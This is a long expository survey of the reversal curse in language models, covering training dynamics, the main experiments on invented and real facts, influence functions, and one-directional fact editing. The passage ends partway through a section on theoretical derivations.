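# The reversal curse and what one-directional knowledge storage implies for learned values

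## How a language model learns a fact

In 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this example to illustrate that a model that has learned a fact from text in one order often cannot produce it when the question comes in the other order. They called this failure the reversal curse. A person uses the same piece of knowledge to answer both questions, but whether a language model does depends on how it learned the fact.

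### Tokens, weights and training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The function's output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Whatever a model has retained about Tom Cruise exists only in the values of these weights, not as a list of facts that an engineer could read. Many of the same weights also affect its output on other subjects.

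Next-token prediction is the procedure that first sets the weights. The model receives the opening of a real text, assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training software compares them with the token that in fact came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. Suppose the text so far is "Tom Cruise's mother is" and the true next token is "Mary". If the model gave "Mary" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The software then computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight that records how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

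$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here θ is the set of all the weights, t is the step number, ℒ is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of texts, and training takes a very large number of steps.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code, after which it can continue almost any document. Finetuning trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, such as several thousand sample conversations. Training by human feedback uses people's comparisons between answers to make the preferred kind more likely. Training by reward does much the same with a score, such as whether a program passes its tests. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. The *International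 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, and less to model size alone.

Most of a model's facts seem to come from pretraining. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research in which models learn new facts slowly from finetuning and can become more prone to fabricate. Finetuning may mainly teach a model to recall facts it learned in pretraining. This matters for interpreting experiments on the reversal curse, because many of them use finetuning to teach models facts about invented people.

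### What a single training step changes

Each training step scores only the predictions that occur in the training text. For the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it scores the model on predicting "Mary" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", and on predicting "Tom" with nothing before it. It does not score the model on predicting "Tom" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", because that prediction does not occur in the sentence. The step can change that prediction only as a side effect, by changing weights that the prediction also depends on.

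The size of the side effect has a simple approximate formula. Call the prediction in the training text u, and some other prediction o. Each consists of a context s and a next token y. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, write the change in the log-probability of o after one step on u as

$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta \,\langle \nabla_\theta \log p(y_o \mid s_o),\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y_u \mid s_u) \rangle$$

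The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the sum of the two gradients multiplied weight by weight. If the two predictions depend on different weights, or on the same weights in unrelated ways, the sum is near zero and learning u barely changes o. If the same adjustments would help both, the sum is positive and learning u improves o. If the sum is negative, learning u makes o worse, which is one way models forget.

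Ren (2025) illustrates this with handwritten digits in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, an earlier doctoral thesis that uses the same approach. Ren gave a small image classifier one training step on a picture of a 4, with a deliberately large learning rate. The step raised the classifier's probability for the label "4" on that picture. It also raised that probability on a picture of a 9, which looks similar to a 4, but hardly changed it on a picture of a 0. The overlap that lets a network generalise from one 4 to the next also made the classifier slightly worse at recognising 9s.

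In language models, the overlap depends on more than shared wording. Ren and colleagues split the side effect into two channels. The direct channel depends on whether the two predictions push the same tokens up and down, and on how similar the model's internal states are in the two contexts. The second, more diffuse channel passes through the readout, the final matrix, shared by all predictions, that converts internal states into token scores. To test whether the second channel mattered, they used the formula to search translations in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish for the match to an English exam question. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direct channel alone found the match for 48.8 per cent of general-knowledge questions and 44.5 per cent of school mathematics problems. Adding the second channel raised these figures to 62.5 and 60.0 per cent. The test measured predicted influence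 rather than what a model had learned after long training, but it suggests that a training step on one text can change predictions on another that shares few of its words.

So what a model learns isn't always confined to the wording that taught it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a training step on "Tom Cruise's mother is" also helps the model complete "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". Berglund and colleagues suspected that it mostly does not, because the update is "myopic" in that it depends only on predicting the mother from the son.

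### Facts, directions and inverses

A fact can be written as a triple of source, relation and target, such as (Tom Cruise, is the child of, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), where the source is whatever comes first in the training text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this order to define a fact's direction. One of its examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the training document names Oasis first, asking where Oasis first played is a forward question, because it follows the order of the text, and asking which famous band first played at the Boardwalk is a reverse question. Direction therefore depends on the text rather than the fact. If the web had been full of profiles of Mary Lee Pfeiffer that went on to mention her son, forward and reverse would be swapped.

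Reversing a fact usually requires changing the relation. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the inverse of a relation R, written R⁻¹, holds between x and y exactly when R holds between y and x. The inverse of "is the parent of" is "is the child of", and the inverse of "is part of" is "has as a part". If (Mary Lee Pfeiffer, is the parent of, Tom Cruise) is true, then (Tom Cruise, is the child of, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) must be true. Swapping the names but keeping the relation gives "Tom Cruise is the parent of Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which is false. A swap like this is guaranteed to preserve truth only when the relation is symmetric, such as "is married to".

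The direction of a one-word relation label such as "child" is easy to get wrong. In one of their sample questions, Efeoglu and Paschke give a sentence about the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage and ask for the relation from Aage to Niels. They count "child" as correct, which fits the reading "Aage is the child of Niels". But one version of the question defines "child" to mean that the subject *has* the object as a child, and under that definition the relation from Aage to Niels would be "father". Writing the relation as a phrase, "is the child of", removes the ambiguity.

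The reversal curse is usually summarized as a failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A", but that inference is valid only when "is" expresses identity. Berglund and colleagues justify the reversal by the symmetry of identity (if A equals B, then B equals A). This works for one of their own examples, "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", because the description fits exactly one person. In "a white horse is a horse", however, "is" places a smaller class inside a larger one, and "a horse is a white horse" is false of most horses. The formal inverse of the original sentence is that the class of horses includes the white ones, and a model that simply exchanged the sentence's two halves would be making a mistake.

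*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that models trained on natural language should not be expected to treat its sentences as symmetric, because those sentences are rarely reversible, even when they look like statements of identity. For example, calling a mental illness the same as a physical illness means something quite different from calling a physical illness the same as a mental one. This is a good objection to the shorthand "A is B, so B is A", but it has much less force against an experiment that fixes the inverse relation in advance. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of setup. The model is trained on A R B, where R is the relation between A and B, and is then asked for A given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. A test that merely swapped A and B might reward "inappropriate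 over-reversal". The questions about Tom Cruise and his mother meet this standard, since the answers to both follow from the same family tie.

### In the prompt and in the weights

A fact can reach a model's output through the prompt or through the weights, which store what the model learned in training. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, and it has to fit into a limited space called the context window. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that learning from the prompt does not change the weights, so what the model learned is gone at the next call unless someone supplies the text again. Researchers call the use of information in the prompt "in-context" and the use of information learned in training but absent from the prompt "out-of-context."

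The reversal curse is an out-of-context failure, meaning that it occurs when the premise is not in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" into the prompt, GPT-4 inferred "B is A" without difficulty. Similarly, *The Future of Facts* cites comparisons in which finetuning generalises substantially worse than in-context learning to held-out reversals and syllogisms.

A test of the reversal curse must keep the forward fact out of the prompt. Jeon and colleagues stress this point and extend it to step-by-step reasoning, which helps a model use evidence it already has available but does not guarantee that a reversed question will lead it to retrieve that evidence from its weights. A model that can search the web may get around the problem by bringing the relevant fact into its prompt, but it cannot always count on finding the right page.

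Out-of-context learning can also be surprisingly flexible, in that a model trained on descriptions of a behaviour can go on to produce it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers finetuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When a later prompt cast the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

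### From facts to norms

Speaking German when cast as Pangolin is closer to a habit than to a piece of information, and so is much of what developers want from post-training. A learned norm is a disposition, produced by training, to act or judge in a certain way in certain kinds of situations. For example, a model has learned a norm of candour if it reliably points out the error in a user's calculation, even when the user has just said how proud they are of the work. This definition concerns only what the model does and leaves open whether it understands the norm or holds it for any reason.

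Training stores norms in the same weights as facts, and by related methods. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies a single analysis of step-by-step influence to both instruction tuning, which uses requests paired with good responses, and preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. Ren extends the analysis to a reward-based method that compares several answers to the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to refusals, in models that turn down harmless requests along with harmful ones. That fault resembles the case of the 4 and the 9, in that training on one input also affects the model's response to another it treats as similar.

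Preference tuning is related to ordinary next-token prediction, but it also makes the worse responses less likely, which next-token prediction never does to a whole response. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the worse responses makes even the desired ones less likely when one popular form of preference tuning runs for too long.

Storing norms and facts in the same weights doesn't show that they behave alike. A fact such as Tom Cruise's parentage has one right answer, and the text that teaches it may nearly always put the same name first. A norm covers many situations, and developers can teach it through thousands of varied examples, which gives overlap between predictions far more opportunity to carry the norm to new situations. Still, every example has some framing, meaning the wording, role, format or task in which a model learns a norm or needs to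 apply it. A model may learn candour entirely as an assistant that answers questions in a chat window, and then need it in an agentic task, such as using tools over many steps to put a company's accounts in order while nobody asks it anything. Norms might be tied to the framings in which a model learns them, much as facts can be tied to the order in which the training text presents their parts.

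## What the reversal experiments found

Berglund and colleagues tested the reversal curse on fictitious people, because facts about real people may already appear on the web in both orders. They had GPT-4 write names and pair each with a description meant to fit only that person. For example, Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies".

### Invented people

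The pairs fell into three groups of 30 facts. The name-first facts always put the name before the description, and the description-first facts did the opposite. The remaining 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model might learn that such facts can be stated in either order and apply this to the other two groups. Every document was one short sentence. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order, because paraphrases had helped models generalise in earlier work.

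Berglund and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on these sentences and then tested it on the name-first and description-first facts, using wordings left out of training. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. They later repeated the experiment on the smallest GPT-3 model with more data, using 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, or 40,000 documents in all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

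| Order in training | Model and data | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | GPT-3 175B, 30 facts | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | GPT-3 175B, 30 facts | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | GPT-3 350M, 100 facts | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Name, then description | GPT-3 350M, 100 facts | 9.8 | 0.0 |

Forward scores for name-first facts are low partly because answers had to match exactly, and a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. That doesn't explain why GPT-3 scored zero in the reverse direction, where the answer is a name.

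A model that scores zero could still have learned something. Training might have raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model would still have answered with something else nearly every time. So Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for three training runs at each of four model sizes, and none of the 12 tests found a significant difference (the p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.81). With 30 facts per run, such a test could miss a small gain, but in 11 of the 12 runs the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. The runs shared the same facts, so this pattern probably means little.

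Berglund and colleagues were looking for a case in which a model inferred the reverse without ever seeing it, rather than a practical fix such as adding reversed sentences to the training text. Models from 350 million to 175 billion weights all failed, as did Llama-7B, a model from Meta. Varying the learning rate and the number of texts per step made no difference, and neither did the paraphrases, the facts shown in both orders or the larger dataset. Prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a set of artificial inputs placed before the prompt, also failed, as did a version of the experiment that used instructions instead of descriptions.

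GPT-3, like GPT-4, could reverse a sentence given in the prompt. After three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 scored 100 per cent in both directions, except for one score of 96.7 per cent at the smallest size. Very small models may lack this ability. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) put statements about fathers and sons in the prompt and found that small GPT-2-type models could favour the wrong name when the question reversed the order. The much larger Mistral-7B seemed not to have this problem.

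### Sentences with no valid inverse

When Berglund, Tong and colleagues presented *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, several readers objected that many "A is B" sentences have no valid inverse, so a good model shouldn't reverse them automatically. One reader added that if a body of text contains "A is B" but never "B is A", the absence is some evidence against the reversed sentence. On this view, people have no general rule for reversing "is". They recognise thousands of narrower patterns, such as a person's name followed by a creative role and the title of a work, and they know which ones can be reversed. A model that fails to reverse a sentence may therefore lack knowledge about composers and chancellors rather than logical ability.

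Experiment 1 avoids the simplest version of this objection because each of its descriptions fits only one person. The reversed facts are therefore true, as Jeon and colleagues require of a fair test. But a reader could still argue that the model had no evidence that the descriptions were unique, which would justify not reversing the facts.

Berglund and colleagues' main reply was about probability. Even a model unsure whether the relation reverses should make Uriah Hawthorne a little more likely than a random name when someone asks who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but, as they pointed out in the discussion, the probability didn't rise at all. They extended the argument to relations that plainly don't reverse. "A mothered B" does not imply "B mothered A", but it does make "B knows A" and "B is related to A" more likely, so a model would do well to form some link from B to A. They also made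 the same point statistically: because writers vary their word order, a name and a description that occur together in one order are more likely than a random pair to occur together in the other.

The objection seems to count against calling the result a failure of logic without explaining the result itself. Berglund and colleagues themselves call the logical reading a simplification. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, not what is true, so its answers can't directly show what it has or hasn't deduced.

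Another reader pointed to a blog post that reported a successful reversal after finetuning GPT-3.5 on invented facts about Tom Cruise. When given the description, the model answered "Tom Cruise". The method apparently didn't work for Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund and colleagues replied that training on a single name may simply make a model more likely to say that name in response to any question. Ruling this out would require showing that "Tom Cruise" became more likely after the matching description than after an unrelated one.

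### Celebrities and their parents

Experiment 2 involved no finetuning. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, ten times over, and counted a success if any of the ten answers was right. GPT-4 succeeded for 33 per cent of the pairs. (A chart in the same paper gives 28 per cent, probably because it averages over the ten answers.)

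The 79 per cent is a share of all the parents GPT-4 was asked for, but the 33 per cent is a share of only the pairs it had already got right in the forward direction. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100 per cent, and it could reverse about a third of them.

This is weaker evidence than Experiment 1, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues suspect that sentences naming the parent first are rarer, but they couldn't check. GPT-4 might also have withheld names it could have produced, since OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals, and the prompt told it to answer "I don't know" when it had no answer. To test this, they put the questions to the original Llama models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training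 probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The reverse question may still be harder for reasons unrelated to order. Many people can share an obscure name. A model can answer a question about Tom Cruise's mother by assuming the question means the famous Tom Cruise, but to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it has to work out which Mary Lee Pfeiffer has a famous child.

The example that made the paper well known, Tom Cruise's mother, turned out to be a poor one. A reader noted that she goes by different names in different sources, and Berglund and colleagues agreed that they should have chosen someone else. They also acknowledged that GPT-4 could sometimes name her son if the prompt changed. One reader usually got the right answer by first asking GPT-4 to list celebrities and their mothers, which puts the forward fact in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues expected GPT-4 to fail more reliably on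 less famous people whose surnames differ from their parents', such as the actor Gabriel Macht. One poor example barely affects the 33 per cent average over 1,573 pairs, but a different prompt might have raised it.

### Models trained from scratch

Experiment 1 used finetuning to teach models facts. One reader predicted that order would matter less, perhaps not at all, for facts that a strong model learned in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had independently run a relevant experiment in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on synthetic text, so they knew everything in the training data.

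The researchers generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. In the richer versions of the data, each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled. They then trained a small GPT-2-style model on these biographies and on ordinary questions about half of the people. The model correctly answered more than 96 per cent of such questions about the other half.

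For the reverse direction, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on questions such as "Give me the full name of the person born on October 2, 1996", again for half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, whether the models were finetuned on the questions after the biographies or trained on both from the start. The models failed even the easiest task, which supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name, out of 400 possible names. Scores improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, so that the question followed the order of the text.

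These results answer the cautious-model objection better than Experiment 1 does. GPT-3's training included 30 facts in both orders, which may be too few to teach it that such facts are reversible. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained on inverse questions about 50,000 people. That was ample training to learn that someone can be identified by birth date and employer, but the models still couldn't identify anyone whose inverse questions had been left out.

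The order of information in the training text also affected what models could recall. When every biography gave the employer before the employer's city, models could name the employer and then the city almost perfectly, but did far worse if they had to give the city first. Some models could recite a full birth date but failed to give the year alone, which came last in the date. The reversal curse may therefore be an extreme case of a more general dependence on the order in which a model learned information.

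Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the reversal tests using GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models about five and a half times larger, with biographies of five million people, and got almost identical results. They concluded that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". The evidence supports this conclusion well for facts that occur in only one order. But even the larger models were small by the standards of 2023, and synthetic biographies are less varied than the web, where many facts occur in both orders.

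To see whether a deployed model behaved similarly, the researchers gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the sentence before or after. It produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent. Few people could recall either sentence, so the researchers added tests that educated Chinese speakers should find easy, such as filling in the missing first character of a common idiom. GPT-4 struggled with the reverse direction on these tests too.

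It did much better with the Bible, where it could often find the verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. Printed Bibles and websites put numbers both before and after verses, so each step follows an order that occurs in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li reasonably count this as forward recall with intermediate steps.

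### Tracing influence in larger models

A third group, at the AI company Anthropic, found the same pattern while studying which training texts shape a model's output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates how much a model's probability for a chosen output would change if one more text were added to the training set. The estimate uses gradients at the finished model's weights, much like the formula for side effects between predictions, without retraining the model for each text.

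"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) looked for the training texts that most supported completing "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". In those texts, the office consistently came before the name. The paper also tested sentences about things that don't exist, so that no model could already know the answer. One test measured how strongly different sentences supported completing "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as they preserved the meaning and put the name last. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence.

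The reversed sentence still had a little influence. When Grosse and colleagues deleted the words about the presidency and left the name, that influence hardly changed. The reversed sentence had been making "Zorald Pfaff" more likely as a string of characters, without connecting the name to the office. Berglund and colleagues suspected the same effect in the Tom Cruise experiment. Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern with a second invented fact, that a substance called gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium.

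The effect of order also appeared in translation. When a model translated English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had English before Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues swapped the two languages in these texts and report that influence fell by at least a factor of ten. In one example printed in full, it fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so little of the remaining influence can have come from the pairing of the languages. This result is useful because translation is a skill with many varied examples rather than a single fact about a name.

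The method has serious limits. It estimates small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through larger reorganisations that the estimate would miss. Their analysis also covered only some of the model's weights and searched only part of the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, later found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the tasks they tried, partly because the approximations are inaccurate at this scale and, more fundamentally, because a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. The influence scores would be weak evidence on their own, but two sets of training experiments that don't rely on these approximations support the same conclusion.

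### Newer models and more natural text

Later tests are closer to ordinary use. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested models on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking for either the next line or the preceding one, without any finetuning. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave the next line 82.7 per cent of the time and the preceding line 34.3 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller Chinese model, scored 75.9 and 38.0 per cent. LLaDA, which doesn't learn by predicting text strictly from left to right, gave fewer next lines correctly but had a much smaller gap between the two tasks, scoring 48.8 and 42.4 per cent.

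Reverse scores above 30 per cent are hard to compare with the near-zero scores of the controlled experiments, because nobody controlled what text these models were trained on. Famous couplets circulate in essays, textbooks and quizzes, so a model could score well without reversing anything if its training text included enough of them in the other order. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) tested models on relations drawn from Wikipedia, and those trained on next-token prediction did worse backward than forward, though well above zero. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that some of the relations probably also appeared in the opposite order elsewhere in the training text.

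GPT-4 and Llama-3 were still failing Allen-Zhu and Li's sample questions in May 2024. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on four reversal benchmarks and found that models could answer in reverse only if training had explicitly made them predict the source, the part of a fact that normally comes first. Newer models have narrowed the gap on some natural material, but the basic finding of 2023 has held up under controlled training.

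### Whether it matters in practice

The essayist gwern accepted the finding in the LessWrong discussion but questioned its importance, arguing that an ideal may not be worth meeting if falling short of it doesn't hurt a model on the tasks people give it. Hardly anyone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If people began to ask, the answer would appear in that order in the training text, and the model would learn it. A two-way link may also take more capacity to store, and it would be wrong for the many relations that don't reverse.

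The authors agreed with much of this. One of them remarked that the curse can't be a strong impediment, since nobody had noticed it before. But Owain Evans, the senior author, replied that the argument works best for facts that many people already care about. In scientific research, an important fact may be new, undervalued or misunderstood, and so may appear in only a few documents, all of which state it in the same order. The curse can also affect ordinary questions. Another reader had asked ChatGPT for which work Ed Witten won a Fields Medal in 1990, and it answered that he had never won one, but it included him when asked who won the medal that year.

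Evans was less interested in reversal itself than in which inferences models can draw from their training data when the premises aren't in the prompt. A reader called leogao went further and conjectured that a model might store the same fact separately for different contexts, as a database may copy one address into many records. What looks like one internal feature for truth, or for human happiness, could then be several unconnected features. For truth, one might respond to text that makes a false claim and another to a test with the wrong answer marked. The reversal experiments don't test this conjecture, since they deal with names, attributes, lines of text and translations.

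## Why next-token training stores an association in one direction

Even a very small model can produce a reversal failure. Suppose a language has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a model predicts each token from the one before it. The model's weights form a table W of scores, with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. The model turns a row into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. All the scores start at zero, so each token initially has a 0.25 probability of coming next.

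Now train the model for one step on the text "A then B", with a learning rate of 1. The update is

$$W[A,y] \leftarrow W[A,y] + \mathbf{1}[y=B] - p(y \mid A)$$

where 1[y = B] equals 1 for the true next token and 0 for the others. The score for B rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other three scores in row A fall by 0.25.

| Current token | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
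| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A is now

$$p(B \mid A) = \frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75} + 3e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.48$$

A second step would raise the probability of B after A to about 0.65, and further steps would bring it close to 1. The reversed prediction, A after B, depends on row B. Training on this text includes no prediction from B, so the gradient for that row is zero, and the probability of A after B stays at 0.25 however long training lasts.

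Training this model on other reversible pairs would not help, because training on both "C then D" and "D then C" changes rows C and D but leaves row B unchanged.

### From a table to shared weights

A real model can't keep a separate row for every possible context. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes all its scores from these vectors with shared weights. Because of this sharing, what the model learns in one direction could in principle transfer to the other, depending on how much the two directions overlap.

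*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes how one weight matrix can store a whole table of this kind. The matrix is a sum of products, one for each association, and each product multiplies an output vector by an input vector and scales the result by the association's score. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal (the inner product of any two is close to zero), multiplying the matrix by one token's vector picks out that token's associations and almost cancels the rest. "B follows A" and "A follows B" are different products in the sum, so adding one hardly changes the result of looking up the other, even though both are stored in the same weights.

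A modest resemblance between A and B doesn't make a model trained on "A then B" more likely to predict A after B. Suppose the model scores y after x as xᵀΘy, where Θ is the weight matrix and starts at zero. All vectors have length 1, A and B have an inner product of 0.1, and every other pair has an inner product of zero. Repeating the training step on "A then B" raises the score for B after A by 0.725. After B, only B's own score rises, by 0.0725, and the probability of A falls from 0.25 to about 0.245. Because B slightly resembles A, learning to predict B after A also makes the model slightly more likely to predict B after B.

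### Keys and values

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates one vector per token position in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions, but only from earlier ones if the model predicts text from left to right. The feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector on its own.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward step has almost the same form as a lookup in a memory:

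$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the vector at one position, and f is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer compares x with each key kᵢ and adds up the values vᵢ, giving more weight to those whose keys match x better. Geva and colleagues proposed that each key responds to a pattern in the input text, and its value encodes which tokens tend to follow that pattern. A layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as x has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

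A lookup like this runs from key to value. If "Tom Cruise" activates the key and the value makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more likely, a prompt that mentions only her doesn't activate the key, so any value retrieved must come from another pair. Berglund and colleagues sketched their explanation in these terms, suggesting that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A, probably in the middle layers, without a matching change to its representation of B.

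In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (the right answer is Seattle) and recorded all the internal vectors. Then they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, here "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They restored the original vectors one position and layer at a time to see which ones raised its probability again. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward steps at that position accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

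This suggests that the model looks up facts about the Space Needle while it processes the words "Space Needle", before it reaches the end of the question. Attention then carries the result forward to the position where the model produces its answer.

### Editing a fact in one direction

To test this account, Meng and colleagues rewrote facts directly in the weights. Their method, ROME, treats one feed-forward matrix W as the store. It computes a key k* from the subject's last token, averaged over a range of preceding text, and finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix by

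$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The matrix C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. The vector Λ holds the correction. The edit affects another prompt only to the extent that the prompt's key overlaps with k*, after adjustment by C.

The edits carried over well to new wording. In a test on 7,500 false facts, GPT-2 XL favoured the new answer over the old one every time on the edited sentence and 96.4 per cent of the time on paraphrases. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. But the edits worked in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that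 changing both takes two edits. The equation explains this, because a prompt that begins with the landmark in Seattle doesn't contain the words "Space Needle", so we shouldn't expect it to produce the key that the edit used.

That result is partly due to the method, since ROME installs only a link from subject to answer. It doesn't show that ordinary training stored the original fact the same way. The fact's location is also uncertain. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes earlier findings that the places identified by this kind of tracing aren't always where edits work best.

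However, other editing methods fail in the same way. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared nine methods on five models. Six of the methods, including ordinary finetuning, change the model's weights. In a typical case, they edited a model to state that Paris is the capital of England, then asked it for the capital of England. With AlphaEdit, then the best available method, Llama-3 8B recalled 98.45 per cent of the edits in the forward direction and 0.88 per cent in reverse. A method that put the new fact in the prompt instead of the weights reached 51.78 per cent in reverse.

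This is a hard test because the benchmark includes only questions the original model already answered, so a successful edit has to displace London as well as introduce Paris. But competition from the old answer can't be the whole explanation, since most methods did not raise the probability of the new answer at all.

One possible cause is that the model reads from left to right. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the vectors at "Space Needle" can't contain information about what comes later, and nothing in the sentence trains the model to use "Seattle" as a key for the Space Needle. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited two masked diffusion models, which don't have this restriction. Such models learn by filling in tokens hidden anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, so either end of a fact can serve as a key. The table gives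 the two models' scores on reverse questions, in per cent.

| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35 | 20.26 |
| Forward association only | 22.52 | 20.13 |
| Forward and reverse associations | 42.03 | 72.97 |
| Both, each fitted to many partly hidden versions of the sentence | 63.24 | 83.57 |

The forward edit didn't improve reverse answers, which improved only when the researchers also added a reverse association. Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly each question activated an edit in LLaDA-8B, on a scale where the edit's own key scores 1. Paraphrases of the edited fact scored about 0.6, but reverse questions scored only 0.08 until the edit included a reverse key, which raised them to 0.56. So even when a model can use a fact in both directions, a change made in one direction may not reach the other.

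### Deriving the asymmetry from training

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent itself creates one-way associations in two simplified models. This result addresses training more directly than edits do, because edits are artificial.

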